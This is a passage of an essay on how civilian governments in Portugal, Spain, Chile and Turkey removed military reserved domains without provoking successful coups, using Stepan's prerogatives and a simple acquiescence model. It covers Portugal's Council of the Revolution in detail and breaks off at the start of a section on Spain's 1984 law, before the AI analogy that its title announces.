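# How civilian governments ended military reserved domains without provoking coups, and what this suggests for functions handed to AI systems

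## What military reserved domains are, and what the four governments inherited

When elected governments replaced military or military-backed regimes in southern Europe and Latin America from the 1970s onwards, the armed forces often kept control of particular matters, such as who became a general, how to spend the defence budget and which court tried a soldier. Political scientists call such a matter a reserved domain, meaning a policy area that elected officials may not decide because another body keeps it for itself. Reformers want civilian control instead, under which elected officials decide defence policy along with all other policy, and officers carry it out.

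Civilian governments in Portugal, Spain, Chile and Turkey took back most of these powers. Portugal did so in 1982, Spain mainly in 1984, Chile in 2005 and Turkey in steps from 2001. No coup succeeded in any of the four countries afterwards, which is a little surprising because the militaries losing the powers could have used force to keep them. A newer, similar problem is how people could recover decisions they have handed to AI systems.

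### Reserved domains and tutelary powers

In *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), Valenzuela distinguished reserved domains from tutelary powers. A tutelary power is a broad, vaguely limited power to supervise the government and its policies. Officers can get it from a formal council, from a clause that makes them "guarantors" of the constitution, or simply from their own conviction that governments come and go while the army is permanent. A reserved domain is narrower and removes one specific area, such as arms purchases or the curriculum of the military academies, from elected officials' control.

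Many unelected bodies limit elected governments without holding reserved domains. Valenzuela left out courts and audit offices, which check compliance with particular laws, and the US Federal Reserve, whose insulation comes from agreement among politicians entitled to make it. But he did count Chile's central bank, whose first board the departing dictatorship had named to long terms. The difference is that elected officials would like to control a reserved domain but hold back because somebody might otherwise bring down the democratic system. This makes the definition hard to apply from outside, since threats are often veiled, and a minister who defers to a general out of fear looks much like one who defers out of indifference.

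Portugal's Council of the Revolution had both a reserved domain and a broader political role. It consisted of about twenty officers from the movement that had overthrown the dictatorship in 1974. Its reserved domain was the armed forces. It made the laws on their organisation and discipline, approved military treaties and decided which officers became generals, according to Freitas do Amaral's *La Constitución y las Fuerzas Armadas* (1988). The constitution also charged it with keeping the country faithful to the spirit of the revolution, a duty with no obvious limits, and the president had to hear its views before naming a prime minister. Freitas do Amaral was defence minister when parliament abolished the Council, so he is a participant as well as a jurist, though his account of its powers follows the constitutional text.

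### Stepan's list of prerogatives

Valenzuela's terms identify reserved domains but don't measure how extensive they are in a given country. To measure that, scholars usually use the political scientist Alfred Stepan's 1988 list of military prerogatives, which are specific powers that the military holds. *Civil–Military Relations in Brazil* (Bruneau and Tollefson, 2014) reproduces the list and applies it again. Its eleven items include whether the constitution gives the military an independent political role, who actually commands the forces, who coordinates defence, whether serving officers sit in the cabinet, how closely the legislature watches budgets and weapons, and whether civilians do the policy work in the defence ministry. The rest concern control of intelligence, the police, promotions, state-owned firms and the courts that try soldiers.

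Stepan scored each prerogative as low, moderate or high against a written standard. For promotions, the score is low if the legislature has approved a promotion law, a military board sends its recommendations through a cabinet minister, and the executive can normally choose whom it likes for the major posts. For courts, the score is low if military judges have almost no jurisdiction beyond internal offences against discipline. For Brazil in 1985 to 1987, just after its generals left office, Stepan scored eight prerogatives high and three moderate. Bruneau and Tollefson, assessing Brazil in 2014, scored six low and five moderate.

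The scores depend partly on judgement. Brazil scored moderate on promotions because the defence minister had gained a veto over the lists but rarely changed them; a stricter judge might have called that high. On the police, Bruneau and Tollefson acknowledge that Stepan's wording would give a low score, but they chose moderate because the army kept helping to police the slums of Rio de Janeiro. They also note that Jorge Zaverucha reviewed fifteen prerogatives in 2000 and found little change since Stepan's time. Scores can also rise again. In 2020 a serving general became Brazil's health minister, although six years earlier the country had scored low on the prerogative covering such appointments.

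Still, the list is useful because it divides military power into separate areas. A government can gain control of some, such as appointments, but not others, such as intelligence.

### What each government inherited

On Stepan's scale, Portugal before 1982 would score high on most of the items that concern defence itself, and not only because of the Council's powers. The chiefs of staff drafted the defence budget, and parliament passed it each year without debate or amendment. According to Freitas do Amaral, the defence minister acted as a go-between and represented Portugal at NATO meetings, but did not direct or control the armed forces. The chief of the general staff held the rank of a prime minister and answered only to the president.

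Chile's dictator, General Augusto Pinochet, left behind the most elaborate set of protections. Montes and Vial (2005) explain in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* that the president needed a majority of the National Security Council to remove the head of the army, navy, air force or national police. After changes in 1989, those four commanders held four of the Council's eight seats, so even a president with every civilian vote had to persuade at least one commander to vote to remove another. The 1980 constitution also put nine appointed senators in a chamber that originally had 26 elected ones. Valenzuela adds that the armed forces drew a large part of their income automatically from copper sales, with a floor at the 1989 level in real terms, and that civilians could not decide how to spend it.

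Spain's officers had much less legal protection. Aguero notes in *The Military in the Constitutions of the Southern Cone Countries* that Spain's 1978 constitution left most military questions to a later statute. The statute that followed in 1980 put a board of the joint chiefs of staff at the top of the military chain of command and left the defence minister outside it. In Turkey, the generals who had seized power in 1980 wrote a constitution that required ministers to give priority to the decisions of a National Security Council on which the top commanders sat.

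| Country | Protected body or power | Legal basis | Removed | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Council of the Revolution: military legislation, promotions to general, oversight of elected government | Constitution of 1976 | 1982 | Constitutional Law 1/82 (30 September) and Law 29/82 (11 December) |
| Spain | Joint chiefs of staff at the head of the chain of command, with the defence minister outside it | Organic Law 6/1980 | 1984 | Organic Law 1/1984 |
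| Chile | Commanders whom the president could not dismiss alone; National Security Council; appointed senators | Constitution of 1980 | 2005 | Constitutional amendment (Law 20.050) |
| Turkey | National Security Council whose decisions ministers had to treat as a priority | Constitution of 1982 | 2001–2003 | Constitutional amendment of 2001 and Law 4963 of 2003 |

Giving each country one row in the table simplifies its history. Chile's Congress did not repeal the copper law until 2019. In Turkey, officers had justified coups by citing a 1961 statute that charged the armed forces with protecting the republic, and the statute kept its old wording until 2013.

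The legal requirements for change also differed a great deal. Chile's constitution originally required three-fifths of both houses for an ordinary amendment, and amending the chapters on the armed forces and the National Security Council also required the approval of two successive Congresses. Portugal's 1982 constitutional revision needed two-thirds of parliament, and Castaño (2025), in *A revisão constitucional de 1982, a extinção do Conselho da Revolução*, warns against treating the outcome as inevitable, since both officers and civilians tried to derail it. Spain needed only an absolute majority in the lower house, so if its governments hesitated, the obstacle was the military rather than the law.

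Some armies kept much more than others. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, Linz and Stepan argue that a hierarchical military is better placed than any other outgoing ruler to impose reserved domains, because it can negotiate its withdrawal as a single organization. Chile fits this argument well, but Portugal fits it badly, since the Council grew out of a revolt by junior and middle-ranking officers and still ended up with one of the widest domains of the four.

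### When officers do better to accept

Valenzuela argued that, in the long run, nobody could maintain tutelary powers or reserved domains without the threat of overthrowing the elected government. If he is right, whether these arrangements last depends heavily on what officers expect a coup to bring them. The following illustration of that expectation is this reference's own, not a model from the literature.

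Suppose that officers believe a coup would succeed with probability *p*. Success is worth *V* to them. Failure costs them *C*, in prison terms, lost careers and disgrace. The coup is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Let *S* stand for the value of what a reform leaves them: their pay, their rank, a respectable mission, perhaps some legal protection. Zero on this scale is a life with no special privileges and no punishment. Officers do better to accept the reform when

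*S* ≥ *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

We can call this the acquiescence condition. If *V* = 100 and *C* = 80, and officers think the odds are even, the coup is worth 50 − 40 = 10, and a reform has to leave them with at least 10. If they put the odds at 0.3, the coup is worth 30 − 56 = −26, and they would accept a reform that left them worse off than zero. Officers could therefore reject a reform at even odds and accept the same reform at 0.3. In the model, when *p* is below 80/180, or about 0.44, the government does not have to offer officers anything to keep them in barracks.

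A government can change three of the four terms. It can lower *p* by retiring plotters, choosing the commanders of key units carefully or building public support. It can raise *C* by making punishment more certain or more severe, and *S* by offering better pay, new equipment or guarantees. With the numbers above, every fall of 0.1 in *p* lowers the threshold by 18. Raising *C* from 80 to 100 lowers it by 10 when the odds are even and by 14 when *p* is 0.3, because the penalty matters more when failure is more likely. Raising *S* leaves the threshold unchanged but gives officers enough to exceed it, and the government may have to keep providing those benefits.

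The remaining term, *V*, is harder for a government to influence because it depends on what officers want power for. It matters most in the account of Portugal in which officers wished to withdraw, since officers who place little value on ruling may stay out even when a coup has good odds of success. The explanation for Spain, where a civilian ministry worked patiently through appointments and reorganisation, is chiefly about *p*. The explanation for Chile, which is about bargaining under inherited rules, concerns *S*, what the officers would still have at the end. The explanation for Turkey emphasises *C*, because a coup would have ended the country's prospect of joining the European Union. Real cases combine these terms, and an army that hopes to benefit from EU membership also has a higher *S*.

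The model's biggest fault is that it treats officers as one actor. A coup needs only a faction, so the condition can hold for the general staff and fail for a group of colonels. Rato (2000), in *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982*, traces the movement that overthrew Portugal's dictatorship to a decree of July 1973 that let former conscript officers overtake regulars in seniority. The first organisers, in his account, were defending their professional interests and had no revolutionary programme. In the model's terms, the government had cut *S* for the middle ranks, who then rebelled.

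The arithmetic also doesn't account for duty and belief. Some officers would refuse to join a coup that was almost certain to succeed, while others would join a hopeless one because they think the nation is at stake. Plotters can also get *p* wrong, because it is a guess, partly about what other officers will do.

The condition also leaves out changes over time. A reform that officers accept this year may lower *p* next year, and the government may then withdraw what it promised because the army is weaker. Officers who foresee this could reject an offer that satisfies the condition today.

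### What counts as success

The absence of a coup does not show that civilians control the military, because the army may be satisfied with what it has. Valenzuela noted that elected governments can succeed one another for years simply because their leaders are careful never to challenge those who escape democratic accountability.

Repealing a law is not enough either. Twenty years after Chile's main reform, Kenkel and Jenne (2025) argue in *Binding militaries to democratic concepts* that civilians in Brazil and Chile defer to the military in making security policy, and that this deference contributes to faulty threat assessment and declining military effectiveness. If they are right, politicians can still leave much of the deciding to officers even when the president has the legal power to decide.

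Rato applies one of the stricter standards for democracy. He follows the political theorist Robert Dahl in holding that elected legislators must have authority over every area of policy, and he concludes that Portugal was not a full democracy between 1976 and 1982. Linz and Stepan are just as strict, since by their definition a country with reserved domains cannot be a consolidated democracy.

A workable criterion for the four countries lies between these. A reform counts as a success if elected officials removed the prerogative in law and then used the power they had gained, and no coup restored the old arrangement. A failed coup attempt does not disqualify a case. Bad government afterwards does not either, which is a real limitation of the test. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan argue in *Toward Consolidated Democracies* that a system is not a democracy if its freely elected rulers infringe the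 constitution and violate individual rights. Turkey can therefore pass this test even if there are serious doubts about whether it is a democracy.

The timing of coup attempts in Spain and Turkey doesn't fit a simple account in which careful reform prevents coups. Spain's attempt, in February 1981, came before its main reforms, so those reforms can't explain why it failed. The failed coup may even have helped bring about reform. Olivas Osuna (2019), in *Revolutionary versus reactionary*, finds that failed coups in both Portugal and Spain helped to tighten civilian control, which makes sense if a failed attempt shows other officers that *p* is low and *C* is real. Some of what looks like Spanish patience could therefore be luck in having incompetent plotters. Turkey's attempt, in July 2016, came more than a decade after its main reforms. The National Security Council had long since lost its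 hold over ministers, yet some officers still thought a coup worth trying.

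## Portugal: the view that officers themselves made withdrawal possible

Portugal's civilians took back the military's reserved domain earlier than civilians in the other three countries did, and some of the officers who held it helped them. The fullest case for this view is *The military and democratic consolidation* by the historian David Castaño, who worked through the archive of the Council of the Revolution. In his account, some people wanted to keep military tutelage and others wanted to end it, and both camps included officers and civilians. He rejects the view that civilians were struggling against officers who clung to their privileges.

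Applying the acquiescence condition to Castaño's account requires distinguishing at least two groups of officers. The generals around the president seem to have placed little value, *V*, on ruling. Some of the officers who had carried out the 1974 revolution valued it much more, but the generals reduced these officers' chance of success, *p*, by separating them from their troops.

### Why officers might have wanted to leave

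Under the dictatorship that fell in 1974, the government kept close control of the armed forces and relied on them to stay in power. Freitas do Amaral writes that officers resented being a political instrument, and that after the coup one of their main demands was to free the forces from government control. A law of 14 May 1974, less than three weeks after the coup, met that demand. So the reserved domain began partly as a way to protect the armed forces from politicians.

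The Armed Forces Movement, the group behind the coup, had also promised in its programme that after a transitional period the forces would confine themselves to defending national sovereignty. Freitas do Amaral calls the reforms of 1982 the fulfilment of that promise. This view suited him, since he was a minister who had just taken powers away from generals and would have liked to think he was carrying out their wishes. Still, the promise was public, so officers who wanted to withdraw could have cited it against colleagues who didn't.

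### The pacts that created the Council

In *A pacted transition?*, Castaño (2024) counts five pacts between 1975 and 1982. A pact is an explicit agreement among a few leaders that limits what each will do and protects what each values most.

| Date | Who agreed | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 1975 | Armed Forces Movement and the parties | Elections go ahead, but the new constitution must include the Council and a military assembly |
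| February 1976 | Council and the parties | Voters choose the president; the military assembly goes; the Council stays |
| Spring 1976 | Moderate officers and three parties | Joint support for General Ramalho Eanes as president |
| Mid-1980 | Eanes's representatives and the Socialists | Socialist support for his re-election, in return for limits on what he could do |
| April 1982 | Leaders of three parties | The Council goes; the forces come under the government; the president loses powers |

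The parties signed the first pact under heavy pressure. On 11 March 1975 a former president, General Spínola, took part in a botched coup. That night a meeting of the Movement approved the creation of the Council, and most of the officers present also wanted to cancel or postpone the coming elections. President Costa Gomes stopped them. The parties, afraid that the elections would not be held at all, then accepted almost everything the officers asked for. According to *O Conselho da Revolução na fiscalização da constitucionalidade (1976-1982)* (Fernandes, 2009), the Council even got the last word on approving the constitution. Mário Soares, the Socialist leader, said his party signed because it saw no other way for the elections to take place normally.

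The elections took place on 25 April 1975, and the parties that wanted a pluralist democracy won 72% of the vote. Radical officers had campaigned for blank ballots to show support for the Movement, but only about 7% of ballots were blank or spoiled. In the pact, the parties had conceded much of the future constitution in exchange for the vote, which showed how little support military rule had.

In November 1975 moderate officers, with Eanes directing operations, defeated the military far left in what seems to have been an attempted coup, although its details remain unclear. The parties now demanded a new pact. In its first draft, the Council gave itself a veto over the choice of prime minister. Francisco Sá Carneiro, leader of the centre-right Popular Democrats, called the scheme a military dictatorship with a liberal façade. Ernesto Melo Antunes, the councillor in charge of the talks, privately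 conceded to his colleagues that the draft gave the military a very strong role in political institutions. The Council dropped the veto and shortened the list of subjects on which it could block laws.

It also gave up a preamble about the "historical mission" of the armed forces to guarantee a peaceful transition to democracy and socialism. This concession mattered less than it seemed to, because the constitution of April 1976 gave the armed forces the same mission in almost the same words.

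Gómez Fortes, in *El 2.º Pacto MFA-Partidos Políticos*, treats both agreements as attempts by the military to limit what an elected assembly could write. They were, but the second pact also gave the second parliament, due in 1980, the power to revise the constitution, so civilians who disliked the Council knew roughly how long they would have to wait for a chance to change it.

### The Council and its president

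The president chaired the Council. Its other members were the chief and vice-chief of the general staff, the heads of the three services and fourteen more officers, eight from the army and three each from the navy and air force. Besides its monopoly on military law, the Council did the work of a constitutional court. It could review any new law before the president signed it, without waiting for a complaint. It could also strike down a law already in force if certain officials, such as the prime minister or the ombudsman, asked it to. The Council had to consult a Constitutional Commission, made up of four judges and four other citizens and chaired by a councillor, but it could ignore the Commission's advice.

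Eanes won the presidency in June 1976 with 61.6% of the vote. Before agreeing to stand, he had made sure that he would also be chief of the general staff and have a decisive say in who succeeded him as head of the army. From July 1976, one general headed the state, the Council and the armed forces. Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, a defeated rival from the military far left, reasonably warned that Eanes could become a dictator. Castaño argues that Eanes used these combined offices to move the army out of politics, and that a president with only one of them could not have done so.

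### Seat or command

Eanes made his most important move on 11 August 1976, four weeks after taking office. He told the Council that members who also commanded troops would have to choose between the two roles. The rule affected five of the eighteen members. Two kept their commands and left the Council, and three kept their seats. One of those three, Vasco Lourenço, also kept his command, because the Council thought one of its members should command the Lisbon military region.

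That was a large exception, since the capital's garrison is the one plotters would most want. It didn't last. Eanes later dismissed both the head of the army and the Lisbon commander after the two officers fell out over the commander's promotion.

Other outcomes were possible in August 1976. About two weeks earlier, a councillor had proposed nearly the reverse of what happened. He wanted councillors in charge of military regions to become generals, to show the Council's strength. If the Council had adopted the proposal, it might have ended up at the top of the chain of command. A member later complained that Eanes had wanted to cut the Council off from the military structure, which seems a fair description of what he did.

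At the same meeting Eanes changed how the country chose its commanders. Until then the Council had played the main role in these appointments. Now the president would appoint the chief of the general staff, and would appoint the heads of the services on that chief's proposal, consulting the Council in each case. Eanes was both president and chief of the general staff, so in effect he both proposed and appointed the service heads. The service chiefs also gained the leading role in filling vacant seats on the Council. Over the next few years, officers who had taken no part in founding the Movement replaced the commanders of the military regions.

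In April 1977 the Council approved a new code of military justice and new rules of discipline. These required everyone in uniform to be strictly non-partisan and strengthened the ordinary hierarchy, which had nearly collapsed in 1975 when whole units took sides in politics. By then the revolutionary officers were in what Castaño calls a "gilded cage", with great powers on paper but few troops. He thinks this arrangement was useful in itself, because radical officers could argue with the chiefs in a meeting room and the quarrel stayed there.

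### What the Council's minutes record

The minutes are the strongest evidence for Castaño's dividing line, because the officers were arguing among themselves and had less reason to perform for the public. In September 1976 one councillor complained that the army's bureaucracy was setting "captains" against "colonels" by persecuting the men who had made the revolution. In April 1977 Melo Antunes told a Hungarian news agency that Portugal could reach socialism only through an alliance of left-wing parties and the officers behind the coup. The vice-chief of the general staff objected that this contradicted his own position and Eanes's. Under pressure, Melo Antunes said publicly that he had spoken only for himself.

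The quarrel went on for years. In September 1978 some councillors regretted that they could no longer play the role they had in 1975, and the head of the air force replied that the Council must give no opening to action "based on the use of guns". In January 1979, when the right was calling for the Council's abolition, some members wanted to publish a protest against what they saw as slander, but the majority refused. By the spring of 1980 the head of the air force was talking of a divorce between part of the Council and the military institution.

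Civilians were divided too. The Communist Party wanted the Council to continue. The conservative parties wanted it abolished as soon as possible, and one speaker at a party congress in December 1978 called it a "postponed dead body". The Socialists were in between and had argued in 1976 for a temporary military presence.

Castaño concludes that Portugal confirms what Douglas Bland, a scholar of civil-military relations, called shared responsibility. Bland argued in 1999 that civilians don't control armed forces alone. Officers who value the rule of law help by keeping their units under control, restricting political activity in the barracks and punishing colleagues who try to overthrow a government. Much of this is hard for a minister to do from outside the armed forces, and before 1982 Portugal's defence minister had no authority to do it at all.

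One successful case can't confirm a general theory. Eanes had also picked the chiefs of staff himself, so their statements to the Council that soldiers should stay out of politics partly reflect his choice and are weaker evidence of what the officer corps at large wanted. Perhaps the archive mostly shows how much one well-placed general could achieve.

### How passive was the Council?

Castaño also argues that the Council was barely using its military powers. Of 275 proposals to promote officers to general, only four came from the Council. The services sent the other 271, and the Council rejected eight of them, or about 3%. The general staffs drafted most military laws before the Council approved them, and the chiefs could issue some rules without going through it.

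The promotion figures are less decisive than they look, because the Council may still have had power even though it rarely refused a name. If the services knew which colonels it would refuse, they could leave them off the list. The Council's own four proposals are better evidence, since it would surely have made more if it had been eager to place its friends.

The Council was much busier outside military affairs. Fernandes counted 223 reviews of whether laws were constitutional between 1976 and 1982. The Council began 96 of them itself, and 107 ended in a ruling of unconstitutionality. It made 17 such rulings in 1977, 23 in 1980 and 14 in 1982, so it was still active at the end of the period. It also helped defeat repeated attempts by the centre-right governments of the early 1980s to open nationalised parts of the economy to private firms, at least once against the advice of its own Commission.

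Carrilho (2005), in *Da consolidação tutelada ao predomínio civil democrático*, takes a milder view of the Council, describing it as more tutelary than interventionist. She says it sent laws back to parliament only twice in six years. Her figure and Fernandes's are compatible if most of the rulings concerned decrees and regional laws, which seems likely.

Fernandes compares the Council with the civilian Constitutional Court that took over this work. The Council carried out 3.14 reviews a month, while the Court carried out 1.36 a month in its first three years. Much of the gap comes from the Council's right to open cases on its own initiative, which the Court didn't have. Without those cases, the Council's rate falls to about 1.8 a month.

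Castaño's view is harder to reconcile with the Council's rulings under Eanes. The Council ruled against about 53% of the measures it reviewed under governments formed by parties, but only 34% under governments Eanes put together himself. Fernandes infers that the Council acted strategically and that its activity depended on the president's relations with the parties in power. If so, Eanes was separating the Council from the armed forces while still finding it useful against politicians.

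The Council had therefore lost much of its hold on the army by 1982, but it still had a working veto over civilian policy, so abolishing it took away real power.

### The bargain of 1980 and the vote of 1982

The Democratic Alliance, a coalition of conservative parties under Sá Carneiro, won a majority in December 1979 but was well short of the two-thirds needed to revise the constitution. It wanted to bypass this requirement with a referendum, and needed a president who would agree to one. It therefore nominated a general, António Soares Carneiro, to run against Eanes, even though it wanted the military out of politics sooner than other civilians did.

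The Socialists and Eanes's representatives made their pact in response. Eanes agreed not to use a referendum in place of the two-thirds vote and not to propose or encourage a draft revision of his own. He would not form any more governments on his own initiative without the parties' prior agreement, and if he won, he would step down as chief of the general staff. The Socialists promised that their draft would not limit the president's powers and that they would seek a balanced distribution of the powers the Council would lose.

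Eanes won by 56% to 40% on 7 December 1980, according to Carrilho (Castaño's article misprints the month as January). Sá Carneiro had died three days before the vote, and the referendum plan ended when his candidate lost. Early in 1981 Eanes gave up command of the armed forces, as he had promised.

The Alliance now held 134 of the 250 seats. Revising the constitution required two-thirds, or 167 (Castaño prints 166), so it needed the Socialists' support. Their parliamentary leader, Salgado Zenha, wanted to honour every point of the agreement with Eanes. Soares didn't, and after he won the party congress in May 1981 he could negotiate with the right. He proposed that the government nominate the military chiefs, and in return the Socialists asked to keep the constitution's economic model, with its large public sector. The leaders of the two largest parties settled the matter at the end of April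 1982. On 12 August parliament approved the revision with 195 votes, 28 more than it needed.

The new text abolished the Council and weakened the president, since governments would no longer answer to him politically. Whether this broke the Socialists' promise is debatable, because the promise covered only their own draft. But Eanes could reasonably feel that he had given up his command for a bargain that the other side then reinterpreted.

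The Council of the Revolution kept legislating almost until it was abolished. Its *Decreto-Lei n.º 434-C1/82, de 29 de Outubro de 1982* revised the status of marshals and admirals under an exclusive power that parliament had already voted to remove.

### President or government?

Nearly everyone apart from the Communists accepted that the Council would be abolished. The harder argument in 1982 was over who should take over its authority. According to Freitas do Amaral, the president, the Council, some of the chiefs of staff and the Communist Party wanted the armed forces to answer directly and exclusively to the president. The Socialists and the two main governing parties wanted them under the government, as in other NATO countries.

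Freitas do Amaral's best argument was that parliament could question and dismiss a government but not a president, so if the president ran the army, nobody would answer to parliament for it. There were also practical objections, since the government would conduct foreign policy while someone else conducted defence policy, and would write a budget that left out the large share spent on the military.

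The revision gave each institution roughly the role it had in other fields. The president remained supreme commander and appointed the chiefs of staff, but only on the government's proposal. Only parliament could legislate on the basic organisation of the forces, and it could now amend their budget. The government directed defence policy and the military administration.

Law 29/82, the defence law of December 1982, placed the forces inside the defence ministry and, together with the constitutional revision, narrowed the meaning of defence. The 1976 constitution had told the armed forces to guarantee the continuation of the revolution and the proper working of democratic institutions, which could justify almost anything. The new definition covered only external aggression or threats. Freitas do Amaral reasoned that if the army's job includes fighting an internal enemy, somebody has to decide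 who that enemy is, and political opponents are the obvious candidates. Troops could still act at home in a state of siege or emergency, but on the orders of the competent civilian institutions.

The law left the chiefs with a good deal of power. The military alone decided promotions up to colonel. For generals, the council of chiefs of staff decided and a Higher Council of National Defence had to confirm the choice. The president chaired that body, and its members were ministers, two members of parliament and the chiefs themselves. The chiefs also held many administrative powers in their own right, whereas in France, Freitas do Amaral notes, the minister delegated such powers. Even after the reform, Portugal would probably not have scored low for promotions on Stepan's scale of prerogatives, because the executive couldn't simply choose its generals. This mattered to officers weighing up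 the reform, because it meant that the politicians who chose the head of the military could not easily interfere in the careers of those below him.

### Eanes's objections

Eanes, the main military reformer in Castaño's account, opposed part of the reform, which is an obvious problem for that account. He disliked putting the forces under the government alone and the cuts to his own office. When parliament passed the defence law, he vetoed it. According to Carrilho, he complained that it turned the defence minister into "a true minister of the armed forces" and restricted soldiers' political rights beyond what the constitution allowed. The large parties refused to change the law, and parliament passed it again, with the Communists voting against.

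Officers can want to leave politics without wanting a minister above them. Eanes plainly wanted the army out of politics, and he did more than any civilian to get it out. But the parties subordinated it to the government over his objections. Castaño's thesis is strong for the army's exit from politics and much weaker for its subordination to the government, although he records Eanes's disapproval and doesn't try to explain it away.

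Eanes's behaviour once he was losing supports Castaño's view. Castaño's 2025 article describes both officers and civilians trying to derail the revision, as one would expect from his dividing line. The most dangerous proposal, which was legal, was for the president to dissolve parliament before the final vote. That would have stopped the revision, and only a newly elected parliament could have taken it up again. The Communists and a smaller party allied with them asked Eanes to do this, and several members of the Council argued for it at a meeting on 14 July 1982, a month before the vote. Others urged him to resign, but he neither resigned nor dissolved parliament.

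His motives are harder to establish. He could have stopped the whole revision by dissolving parliament, but he did not. He may have believed that elected politicians were entitled to decide. He had also promised the Socialists to keep out of the details of the revision, and voters might well have returned the same majority. He did veto the defence law, but a united majority could pass it again. He seems to have disagreed with the result without trying to prevent it.

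Some of the officers who still wanted a part in politics went on to seek votes through a new party, the PRD, founded in 1985. Carrilho compares the party to a decompression chamber.

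## Spain: the view that a civilian ministry did it step by step

Spain had few generals like Eanes. Its armed forces had been the mainstay of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, and they were still united and overwhelmingly conservative when he died in 1975, according to Bruneau's *Spanish Case Study* (2000). The usual explanation of how Spain brought them under control therefore mainly credits civilians, especially Narcís Serra, defence minister from 1982 to 1991. Serra, an economist and former mayor of Barcelona, also has his own theory of what he did.

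### Serra's model

In *The Military Transition*, Serra treats military reform as a separate transition that continues for years after a country has held free elections. He argues that progress has to include new laws and institutions, changes to officers' careers and doctrine, and control of the level of conflict. Any one of these might fail without the others. A law that puts a minister above the generals won't achieve much if cadets still learn that the army is the guardian of the nation, or if terrorists are killing so many officers that the rest feel they are at war.

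Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Narcís Serra's *The Military Transition* summarises his practical advice. A government should reduce the military's autonomy in steps, and the most important step is to create a defence ministry led by a civilian, backed by a law defining who is responsible for what. The minister's best means of influence is control over money. He should ask the generals for their opinions but never negotiate with them, because an army that negotiates its position with the government is still autonomous. The main parties should also agree on the reform, since otherwise each will be tempted to seek the army's support against the others. The process is complete when the government decides military policy and the armed forces have the same standing as any other department.

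Serra can explain what he was trying to do and how he persuaded the cabinet, but he can't show that a faster reform would have failed, because Spain never tried one. He also worked out the model long after the reforms. In *La transición militar* (2008), the original Spanish edition of his book, he recalls that lectures in Santiago in 2002 and Belgrade in 2003 forced him to put his experience in order, including what he had learned from advising other governments.

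In a lecture at Oxford in January 1986, closer to the events, Serra said that the Socialists had offered voters a broad defence programme in 1982 (*La política española de defensa*, 1986). But Navajas Zubeldia (2011), in *El fin del «problema militar»*, draws on later interviews to say that the party had no worked-out military policy, only the wish of Serra and the prime minister, Felipe González, to prevent further coups. Both may be right, because the programme's aims were very general, such as making the forces more effective. Still, some of what was later described as a plan was probably not planned at the time.

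Serra's claims in the Oxford lecture are also more modest than those in the model. He said reform sped up after 1982 because democracy was more secure, not because the new ministers were more capable. He credited much of the success to the forces' own effort to adapt. As a serving minister, he had good reason to flatter his officers, but his point about timing is more convincing because it went against his own interest.

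### The coup attempt of 23 February 1981

On the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, stormed the lower house of parliament while it was voting to confirm Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo as prime minister. They held the deputies and ministers hostage for 18 hours. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, and General Alfonso Armada, who had once served in the royal household, tried to put himself forward to lead a coalition government. Shortly after one in the morning King Juan Carlos denounced the coup on television, and it collapsed within hours. The Supreme Court later sentenced Tejero, Milans and Armada to 30 years in prison.

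In February 2026 the Spanish government published 153 secret documents about the 1981 coup attempt. They include transcripts of telephone calls between plotters, with an instruction to shoot to kill after one warning shot, and intelligence reports on officers who still favoured a coup after this one failed (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, 2026). According to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026), the documents also confirm that at least six members of the secret services took part in the plan or knew of it.

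Much of the record is still missing. According to an unsigned account, the king's order to uphold the constitution went out to the regional commanders at 10.35 pm, but he had been in contact with them earlier, and nobody has released those conversations. There is also no trace of the calls made from inside parliament, which the head of the emergency government had ordered the telephone company to intercept. The government estimates that the release covers about a quarter of the material located so far. The trial file remains secret, because ministers can declassify only the executive's own papers.

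Armada had a list of ministers for his proposed government that included Socialists and Communists. The documents don't establish how many of them knew about it, and this is the most important gap for Serra's model. If some did, Spain in 1981 still lacked the agreement among parties that Serra considers essential. Otherwise, the list shows only whom Armada hoped to include.

After the 1981 coup failed, plotters planned another for 27 October 1982, the day before the election that brought the Socialists to power. Navajas Zubeldia concludes that the defeat of 1981 had not protected Spain against further attempts. Serra therefore took office when a coup was still a real possibility. This is consistent with Olivas Osuna's finding that failed coups helped to tighten civilian control, since a government can learn from a coup even if some officers would like to repeat it.

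### Two chains of command

Bruneau thinks that civilians provoked the 1981 coup partly by asserting control very quickly when officers were already angry about the legalisation of the Communist Party and autonomy for the regions, and that politicians learned from it to moderate their approach. The historian and retired colonel Fernando Puell de la Villa argues nearly the opposite in *Modernización de las fuerzas armadas durante el reinado de Juan Carlos I* (2021). He thinks the governments before 1981 made a serious mistake by leaving the armed forces their autonomy in the hope of calming them.

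The way the ministry worked in those years mostly supports Puell. General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, whom Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez put in charge of defence in 1976, built it from the parts Franco had left. In February 1977 he gave command of the forces to a board of the joint chiefs of staff. The defence ministry followed in July, to provide the board with money, people and equipment. Career officers had to fill all its senior posts and serving personnel had to fill the rest, down to the clerks, with a third of the places for each service. The first civilian minister, Agustín Rodríguez Sahagún, arrived in 1979 and was unhappy that he couldn't choose his own staff, but he didn't dare change the rule. It is hard to see this as a rapid assertion of civilian control, though the rest of Spanish politics had changed quickly.

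Spain therefore had two lines of authority, a military one headed by the joint chiefs and an administrative one headed by the minister. Organic Law 6/1980, printed in the official gazette (BOE 1980), was supposed to settle how they fitted together. One article put the joint chiefs at the head of the military chain and made them answer to the prime minister, who would normally act through the defence minister. The next article placed the head of each service under the minister's authority.

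The 1980 law's fault was that it was ambiguous. It put the prime minister in charge of "the government's" action on defence but never stated outright that he could give the armed forces orders. Serra exaggerated when he said years later that the law left the government no role at all, and Puell exaggerates when he writes that it made no reference to the forces' dependence on the executive.

The ambiguity was dangerous because most officers, according to Puell, believed that the chain of command bypassed the government and led straight to the king, who was supreme commander. The far-right press constantly repeated this idea. Puell says it encouraged many officers to join the 1981 coup, whose planners claimed that the king had authorised it. The confusion raised *p*, the chance of success in the acquiescence condition, because plotters could present a mutiny to their colleagues as obedience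 to the king.

### The law of 1984

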